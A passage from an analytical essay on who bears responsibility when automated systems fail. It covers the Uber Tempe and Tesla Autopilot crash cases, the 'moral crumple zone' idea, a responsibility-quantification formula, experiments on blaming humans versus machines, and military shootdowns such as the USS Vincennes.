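Uber could have made these decisions differently with existing technology. By December 2018 it had put two people back in each car, installed a device that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second delay.

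### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The board does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

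Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged no Uber manager or engineer. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she accepted a plea bargain, admitted the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

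The criminal law held one person to account, the operator, who was the lowest-ranking person involved. Investigators could tell what the software had computed at intervals of a fraction of a second, and they could trace the one-second delay to a deliberate choice by engineers. Watson expected this kind of traceability to make machines more accountable, but in this case the record used most clearly against any individual was the video of the operator's eyes.

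### Benavides v. Tesla

The case against Tesla ended differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. Tesla instructs drivers to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

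Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had not been driving safely. Tesla also said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and monitored them better. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case for law students, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. The car did not stop for them, just as the car in Tempe did not stop for a hazard its computer had detected.

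McGee settled separately and was not a defendant at the trial. Before it began, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers of the risks. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission did not by itself put all the blame on him, especially since he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash. She also noted that an owner might have trouble finding the warnings in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

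In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Parameter, a financial news site, gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for one claim and $23.1 million for the other, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its conduct, so the jurors evidently thought Tesla deserved punishment in addition to paying its share of the compensation. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the jury awarded against it.

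The two sides also fought over the crash data. The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes, but for years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the record. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its own. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealment. Tesla conceded that it had handled the data badly but denied hiding it on purpose. Either way, the plaintiffs needed an expert to get evidence that Tesla already had. Cruise's regulators similarly depended on the company to tell them about the dragging.

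In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida. The plaintiffs answered that the jury heard enough to conclude that defects in the car led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, rather than any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided at that point.

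Outside groups have taken sides because the principle applies well beyond Tesla. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent drivers' recklessness (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each group is defending its members' income, but the manufacturers' argument is weaker for a supervised car than for most products, because its designers have to plan for inattentive drivers.

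### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside take less of the force. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead. When the system fails, blame falls on the person nearest to the failure, even if they had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators for misjudging the state of the reactor. A light on their panel had gone out when the control system sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open.

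The idea contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the operator could not have done much. The second is that people give her more than her share of the blame and give others less than theirs.

The Tempe crash supports the claim about blame fairly well. The NTSB named failures by the operator, the company and the state, but prosecutors pursued only the operator. The claim about control is more doubtful. Vasquez could disconnect the software at any moment by braking or steering, she had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds, and her instruments did not mislead her. But she lacked help in staying alert. She was 39 minutes into her drive on public roads, past Bainbridge's half-hour limit, on a route she had completed 73 times before.

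Benavides has so far fit the idea less well. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, the nearest human, but it also held Tesla liable, and the company will pay $243 million if the verdict stands. The difference may be partly due to the case being civil. Florida's civil courts let jurors divide fault by percentage, including fault on the part of someone who has already settled. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and a company's failings are often spread across many people, none of whom did enough to be convicted.

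A good reply to Elish in cases like these is that someone who accepts the job of watching, and then doesn't watch, is rightly to blame. Uber paid Vasquez to supervise the car, had trained her for at least three weeks, and banned phones at the wheel. Arizona law also prohibits drivers from viewing video. Sharks would have kept Fischer's John from reaching the child, but nothing prevented Vasquez from braking. Her case also differs from the drift of attention that Bainbridge described. Someone whose mind wanders after half an hour of empty road may be doing as well as anyone could, whereas Vasquez put on a television show and had set up her phone before she left the garage.

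Defenders of Vasquez can answer that Uber should have foreseen her distraction, which is a strong argument against Uber but not much of a defense of her. Managers had caught 18 operators using phones even though they checked only occasionally, so there were probably others, and the NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. But a cashier who steals is still a thief, even if the shop could predict that some cashiers would steal and therefore had a duty to check the tills.

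Uber can deserve more moral blame without Vasquez deserving less. Damages differ because the jury's percentages have to add up to 100. Vasquez may have deserved her conviction, even though managers who deserved to answer for their own choices never had to. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning about those managers. It is a reason to excuse operators only where they could not have done better, as may have been true of the Lion Air captain, who was fighting a system that Boeing had left out of his manual.

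McGee is partly easier to excuse than Vasquez, because nobody had trained or paid him to watch for failures and he had bought a product called Autopilot. He is also partly harder to excuse, because he took his eyes off the road at over 60 mph and, if Tesla is right about the accelerator, was partly driving the car himself.

### Measuring the human's share

Courts and investigators judge an operator's share of responsibility after an accident. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate one kind of share beforehand, from the design of the system. They want to know how much of what the system does comes from the human and could not be predicted from the machine alone. Their formula is:

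Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- **Z** is the action that the whole system finally carries out, such as braking or not braking.
- **Y₁ … Yₘ** are the machine's measurements of *m* features of its surroundings.
- **Yₐ** is the machine's analysis of those measurements, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the world.
- **Yₛ** is the action that the machine selects.
- **H(Z)** is the entropy of Z, a measure from information theory of how uncertain an outcome is. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each outcome by log₂ *p*, adds the results and changes the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.
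- **H(Z | …)** is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows everything after the bar, which here means everything the machine measured, computed and selected.

The result is the human's share, which ranges from 0, when the machine's variables completely determine the outcome, to 1, when they provide no information about it.

Suppose a supervised car makes 1,000 proposals, 500 to change lane and 500 to stay in lane, and the supervisor can reverse any of them. She approves nearly everything, reversing 10 proposals of each kind. The car therefore changes lane 500 times (490 + 10) and stays in lane 500 times. Without knowing the proposals, an observer would face an even chance each time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the proposal can predict the outcome with 98% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is:

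−(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14 bits

The supervisor's share is 0.14 divided by 1, or about 14%. That is higher than the 2% of proposals she reversed, because rare reversals are hard to predict and so carry a lot of information. Other rates of reversal give these shares:

| Proposals reversed | Human's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
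| 50%, at random | 100% |
| All | 0 |

The last two rows show the limits of the measure. It would assign full responsibility to a supervisor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin, because nothing about the machine would help predict her choices. If she instead reversed every proposal, it would assign her none, because her choices could be predicted perfectly from the machine's. The formula measures how unpredictable the human makes the outcome, which matches her influence only if she is using her judgement.

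Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that distinguishes targets from harmless objects that resemble them. They assume that its operator has the final say and makes ideal use of both the machine's advice and her own information. Her share of responsibility depends largely on how well she and the machine can each tell the two kinds of object apart. With the example's settings, and if she and the machine give the same weight to each kind of error, her share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is, and almost to zero once it is three times as good. If they are equally good, her share is about 40% to 60% when both are skilled and 60% to 80% when neither is, because she has little reason to follow a poor machine. Her share also rises if she and the machine's designers disagree about which errors are worse.

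Whether the operator must approve each action or can only veto it makes no difference in this model, because she receives the same information and makes the final decision either way. This supports the paper's main conclusion that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that she will have much effect. But the two arrangements are equivalent only because the model leaves out time. A person who has to approve an action can stop it by doing nothing, whereas a person with a veto has to react before it is too late. Time was decisive in Tempe, where the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

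Two further assumptions limit how far the model applies to real cars. The formula requires reliable probabilities from a system whose behaviour does not change, but companies update their software and supervisors become bored. Everything on the machine's side is also treated as "automation", so the engineers who chose a one-second delay and the managers who removed the second operator are not represented separately.

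The largest omission is moral responsibility. Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from the duties that come with a role and from legal and moral responsibility. They worry that an organisation can give someone the duty of supervising a system without giving her real influence over it, exposing her to unjustified legal liability and self-blame. The model can help identify such cases before an accident. A designer who calculated that the human's share of causal responsibility was 2% would have good reason to stop describing the human as the safeguard.

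A low share does not excuse the supervisor, though. The software chose nearly everything the car did in the 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, so Vasquez's share for that period would be close to zero. It would have been just as low if she had watched the road carefully and found nothing to correct. A supervisor who falls asleep also scores zero, and people would blame her for sleeping. The formula measures what a human adds to the outcomes on average, while the complaint against Vasquez is that she added nothing on the one occasion when she needed to act.

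An older model by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead measures responsibility for single events. As Douer and Meyer explain, it gives an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for the agent's action to decide the outcome. If Vasquez's attention alone would have prevented the crash, N is 0 and she scores 1. If Volvo's emergency braking alone would also have prevented it, as most of the simulations suggest, Uber's decision to switch it off scores 1 as well. Douer and Meyer set this model aside because it is deterministic and retrospective, which makes it little use to someone designing a system. Its advantage for judging the Tempe crash is that the two scores do not have to add up to 1.

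## Experiments on blame: are humans excused more readily than machines?

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator of the Tempe car, but nobody at Uber, and the Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to George McGee. Neither outcome fits Watson's claim that people give a human in control the benefit of the doubt. But Vasquez and McGee had both taken their eyes off the road, so their cases are weak evidence of how people judge a human and a machine that behave equally badly. Psychologists test this by describing an accident, varying who or what was in control, and comparing how much blame people assign.

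### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) presented participants with hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine. A human watching over a machine resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a machine watching over a human resembles an emergency system that takes control. Participants rated each driver on scales from 0 to 100.

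In some of the crashes, the primary driver was steering safely until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. In other crashes, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, much as in Tempe. Both drivers had made a mistake, and in all five studies participants blamed the human more than the machine.

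| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver had caused the death. Study 5 was the only one with a nationally representative sample of Americans, and it found a gap between human and machine drivers about a seventh as large as in the first two studies. The gap was in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the effect is probably real, but it may be small outside the online panels that psychologists usually recruit from.

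In Study 2, the machine's rating for failing to avoid the pedestrian was 75.6 when the car had no human driver, 59.5 when a human supervised the machine, and 48.5 when the machine was only the human's backup. People are quite willing to blame a machine, but they blame it less when a human can share the blame, which is roughly what Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone predicts.

Awad and Levine concluded that juries would be too lenient with carmakers, and that federal safety rules might have to compensate. As they expected, the jury in Benavides assigned more of the fault to the driver than to Tesla, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone. Those jurors had sat through a trial about Tesla's conduct, whereas the participants in the experiments had read a brief account of a crash.

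### When only one of them is at fault

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues found a bias against the machine in experiments where a human and an automated system shared control of a car and one of them caused a crash. Participants assigned more blame when the automation was the cause, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). They also thought the victim should get more compensation, and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu suggests that crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, such as anger, which increase the blame.

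Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, also found that people blamed machines more than humans, although Awad had led the study that found they blamed machines less. They gave each participant several stories about a single driver, either a human or a machine, whose mistake caused a crash. In the first study, 198 people took part, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. A second study, with 317 people, found the same overall, but its result for easy driving situations was inconclusive.

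The main difference between these results is probably whether participants had anyone else to blame. Awad's participants could compare two drivers who had both failed and shift blame from one to the other, while Franklin's saw only one driver and had no human to compare with the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants altogether. In the last, they found the same kind of trade-off, in which the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. But they found no bias for or against machines, and people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm.

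This does not fully explain Liu's result, because the cars in his study also had a human on board. When only one driver made a mistake, Awad and Levine found hardly any difference between human and machine, while Liu found a clear one. Different wording or samples might explain this, and running both designs on the same sample would help settle it.

Blame also depends on whether the human could have intervened. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that he had become less able to step in, for instance because his mind had wandered. This supports Elish's claim about misplaced blame better than the Tempe case does. Other studies the paper cites found that blame shifts to the vehicle or its maker when the car has no pedals, steering wheel or switch for overriding it. People who supervise machines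 may feel differently about their responsibility than those who judge the supervisors. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing simulated drones felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held the users of driverless cars responsible for accidents, even users who had only taken a driverless taxi. Participants did so because they thought users should have foreseen what might happen, not because they thought users controlled the car. If Watson is right that passengers hand over control, some of the public apparently still holds them responsible for doing so.

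### Excuses for hard choices

People seem to judge human drivers more leniently than automated cars in dilemmas like Watson's, where the driver cannot avoid hitting someone. Participants in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* generally judged a human driver's action more permissible than the same action by an automated car. One explanation is that people can more easily imagine being the driver, with a split second to decide, than being the car.

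However, people also make some allowance for difficulty when they judge machines. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, the average blame across human and machine drivers was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complex one. The researchers described the difference between humans and machines as small relative to the 100-point scale.

They also tested whether people blamed machines because they expected machines to drive better, but participants thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake. People may still hold machines to a higher standard without expecting them to meet it.

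Experiments outside driving also give mixed results. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. People blamed humans and AI systems similarly for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned humans more responsibility for present and future duties. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI more than a human when the human set a harmless goal and the AI pursued it by illegal means. When the researchers varied the roles, however, participants blamed the human more than the AI even for the same action.

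Together, these experiments give Watson little support on blame. The clearest evidence that people blame humans less than machines comes from dilemmas, which are rare on real roads. When a human and a machine both fail in an ordinary way, people usually blame the human more.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

Watson was writing about people getting into vehicles, so a better test is how safe they want a vehicle to be before they ride in it. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies of this question.

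In the first experiment, 1,745 people from a nationally representative American sample imagined taking a ride with Uber or Lyft. About half gave the minimum safety they would accept from a self-driving car, and the others gave the minimum they would accept from a human driver whose safety record was available. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. When the car or driver would avoid 75% or 90% of accidents, more people accepted the human than the machine.

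Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer. Nobody could use this scale to report being a worse driver than average, so in the second study 896 people ranked themselves against other American drivers instead. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

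The third study recruited 1,925 people online. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but were satisfied with a human driver who was safer than 68%. This gap of 11 percentage points is the best evidence for Watson's claim, since people held the human to a somewhat lower standard. Still, they wanted the human driver to be well above average too.

The researchers told half of this group that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and asked for less safety from human drivers. The researchers detected no such change in the safety they asked for from self-driving cars, so overconfidence probably does not explain much of that demand, even though the two are correlated.

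Wanting a car to drive better than the average human can be reasonable. The average includes drunk drivers, so a sober, careful person who switched to a car only slightly better than average would be less safe than before. A taxi passenger has less reason to think this way, because someone else would usually be driving her anyway.

All these answers were about hypothetical cars. The third study also took place on 22 May 2018, about two months after the Tempe crash, when driverless cars had been getting bad publicity. Waymo now claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, more than the 66% that the median participant claimed for their own driving, and many people pay to ride in its cars. Riding in an automated car may also change people's minds. Liu's group took 300 people for a ride in a partly automated car and found that they trusted such cars more afterwards.

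### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The demand for extra safety is partly an example of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one task, participants predicted from business students' applications how well the students would do. They then chose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Before choosing, some had watched the model make forecasts, some the human, some both and some neither.

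The model was more accurate than the human, but people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. If passengers react the same way, a robotaxi company that publishes every crash could lose their trust even if its record is better than a taxi driver's. But forecasting differs from driving because nearly every forecast is at least slightly wrong, while most taxi rides give passengers no reason to complain.

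The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked participants to predict students' scores in a standardised mathematics test. Fewer than half chose to use a model's forecasts when they had to accept them unchanged, but about seven in ten did when they could adjust them slightly. Whether the limit on adjustments was 10 percentile points or two made little difference.

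People in these experiments seem to have wanted some control, but not much. This suggests that Watson's passengers may be content because they can tell the driver where to turn, rather than because the driver is human. If so, a robotaxi with a button for pulling over would provide much of what they want.

Giving people a little control can have drawbacks, though. A passenger who grabs the wheel for a second can cause a crash, whereas changing a forecast by two points does little harm. If the studies of partly automated cars are right, an override that makes people willing to use a car also makes them easier to blame when it crashes.

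### A pilot, a drone and an AI facing the same strike

Experiments on weapons show yet another pattern. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, takes its dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike could kill terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but it might also kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

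The first study had 720 participants. Of those who judged the pilot, 26% thought it morally wrong for him to cancel and 15% thought it wrong for him to launch. For the machines, 20% thought it wrong to cancel and 28% thought it wrong to launch. The pilot also got more blame than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. The effect was small, but a second study with 549 people found it again for the AI.

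People wanted the same thing from humans and machines. When the researchers asked what the pilot, drone or AI should do, before saying what it did, between 80% and 83% of people supported launching in each case. Malle and Scheutz (2021) drew the same conclusion in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* from a summary of research on life-and-death decisions.

Malle and colleagues think the difference lies in the excuses available. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved order, which he would defy by cancelling. People may see a machine as standing outside the chain of command, so that orders neither excuse it nor count against it. In a third study, with 556 people, the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame he got for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, although the statistical evidence for this change was weak. When they mentioned only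 once that the drone was autonomous, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant.

This result fits poorly with Watson's claim that people trust humans because they count on a human's free will and empathy. Participants blamed the pilot most when he used both and spared the child, and excused him when he did as his commanders wanted.

The researchers also had to exclude many people who refused to treat a machine as a moral agent. In the first study, they excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, most of whom assigned the machine little or no blame. The published averages therefore leave out the view, held by about half of those who read about the drone, that asking how much blame it deserved made no sense.

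Opinion polls measure support for armies having autonomous weapons rather than blame. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that the political scientist Charli Carpenter published in 2013, 55% opposed the weapons. An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, taken in 28 countries at the end of 2020, found 61% opposed and 21% in favour. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), by Michael Horowitz, reports two survey experiments in which Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Many people who oppose the weapons in a simple poll may therefore accept them in a war.

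### Whether the double standard is irrational

The argument against demanding more of machines is that more people would die. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which compared policies for introducing self-driving cars. Over 30 years, allowing the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, partly because the cars would improve faster once they were on the road.

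About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. If cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving, roughly 3,700 of them would have lived. Each year spent waiting for a better car would lose about that many lives again, unless early crashes frightened people into rejecting the technology for longer. The real figure for any one year would be much smaller because nobody could replace every car at once.

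Some of the resistance to autonomous vehicles looks irrational. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines, one with a 2% chance of not working and another with a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, accepting nearly twice the total risk to avoid the small chance that something meant to protect them would hurt them. A passenger who prefers a more dangerous human driver for this reason is making the same trade.

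But there are better reasons to be strict with a new machine. One is that small improvements in safety are very hard to verify. A fleet with a death rate 10% below the American average would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles before deaths alone could show a statistically significant difference at the usual 95% level. A fleet with a rate 50% below the average would need about 1.3 billion. Regulators can learn sooner from injury crashes, which are more common, but a small improvement still takes more driving to verify than a large one. Requiring a large margin of safety is therefore partly a way to ensure that the safety claim can be checked.

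Software errors also repeat across a fleet, because every car runs the same code, whereas one taxi driver's habit of misjudging school buses may not be shared by others. An update can change the average risk of a ride overnight, so a good record over the past year is weaker evidence about next week than it would be for an experienced driver. Shared code does not by itself make the average ride more dangerous, and it lets a company correct a fault in every car, as Waymo tried to do with school buses.

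It makes sense to distrust every car that runs the same faulty software. It makes much less sense to distrust another company's cars because of that fault, unless the companies share a method or a supplier. People tend to generalize too far from one machine to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), one AI agent's immoral act lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, while a human's immoral act did not affect their opinion of humans in general.

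The remaining reason for strictness is that the threat of blame may restrain people less when they act through machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The paper warns that this gives people a stronger incentive to delegate morally sensitive decisions.

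Blame that people put on the machine can also shift to the wrong party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a scam in which a cloned voice faked a kidnapping. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. After being told that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, all the jurors divided the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

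A victim who is assigned part of the machine's blame may get less compensation, and under some American rules none. If the law does not reliably make companies pay for the harm their machines do, it is reasonable to demand more safety before the machines go into use. Changing the law would be a more direct solution. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full damages from any one of the parties that deployed or used the AI carelessly. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first and determines who was at fault afterwards would achieve something similar for self-driving cars. Under such rules, unclear liability would no longer be a good reason to keep a safer car off the road, although doubts about whether it is safer could still justify doing so.

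## Weapons that humans controlled in name, and their mistakes

Like taxi drivers, people who operate weapons need both good faith and competence to deserve the benefit of the doubt. In the three shootdowns below, from 1988, 1994 and 2003, nobody seriously doubted the operators' good faith, but their competence was in serious question, and machines had supplied much of their information. Investigators studied these cases because they went wrong, so the cases show how human control can fail, but not how often.

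### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, recorded the airliner's flight second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the recordings with the crew's testimony.

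| Minutes after detection | What the data show | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, leaving an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft | Treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 3 | Civilian transponder code | Picked up a brief military code and identified an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
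| 5 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| 6 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 7 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain fired |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. A crewman had selected the airliner on his screen, but the area where his equipment checked for transponder codes did not move with the airliner. It stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds.

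The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer who was shouting by the end, though his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. Investigators also thought that he might have read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and that others might have mistaken it for altitude.

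In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) attribute the mistake to the machine instead. They say Aegis changed the airliner's track number without the captain realising, and reassigned the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told about the wrong aircraft. The US Department of Defense inquiry found that no confusion of tracks between ships had occurred in the critical minutes. If Bode and Watts are right, the system's designers deserve more of the blame.

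The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision. But the officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude at a glance. It was on the console in front of him, and he passed on the reports of a descent without looking. Rogers was watching large screens that could not display altitude.

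The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data. According to Bode and Watts, its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. So a human could judge the aircraft correctly from that data, although the Sides was not in a gunfight at the time.

This may be weaker evidence for Watson than it looks. Aegis had the altitude right when the people had it wrong, but it could not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. An unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would still have counted as a possible attacker. If Crowe was right, software that followed the same rule might also have fired, and perhaps sooner, since the crew had planned to shoot at 20 miles and Rogers chose to wait.

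The recordings also showed errors in what officials had told the public. Crowe had first said that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted all three claims.

No one was punished, even though investigators had established what happened. Crist gave the air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary did so. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The navy later decorated Rogers for his period in command, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families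 without admitting liability.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s did not know this. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former navy fighter pilot, discusses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

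The F-15s' equipment gave the pilots almost no sign that the helicopters were friendly. The helicopters were using a transponder code meant for flights outside the zone. A second, encrypted check also failed, and investigators could not establish why. The pilots did not expect to find friendly aircraft in the zone. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds, which Black Hawks resemble more closely when they carry external fuel tanks. His wingman saw two helicopters but did not clearly confirm the type.

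The pilots seem to have created much of the time pressure that Cummings uses this case to illustrate. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launch, and the helicopters were not attacking anyone. The pilots could have flown past again more slowly, or asked the controllers directly whether any army helicopters were in the area.

The air force charged the wingman with negligent homicide but dropped the case. It court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him in 1995. After public criticism, the head of the air force barred both pilots and several of the radar aircraft's crew from flying duties for at least three years.

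One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident, according to Cummings. Most of the people who made them were not in the F-15s, so replacing the pilots with software would have left many of the errors in place. An autonomous fighter would have received the same wrong code and misleading flight schedule, and would have done better only if it could tell a Black Hawk from a Hind.

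### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total.

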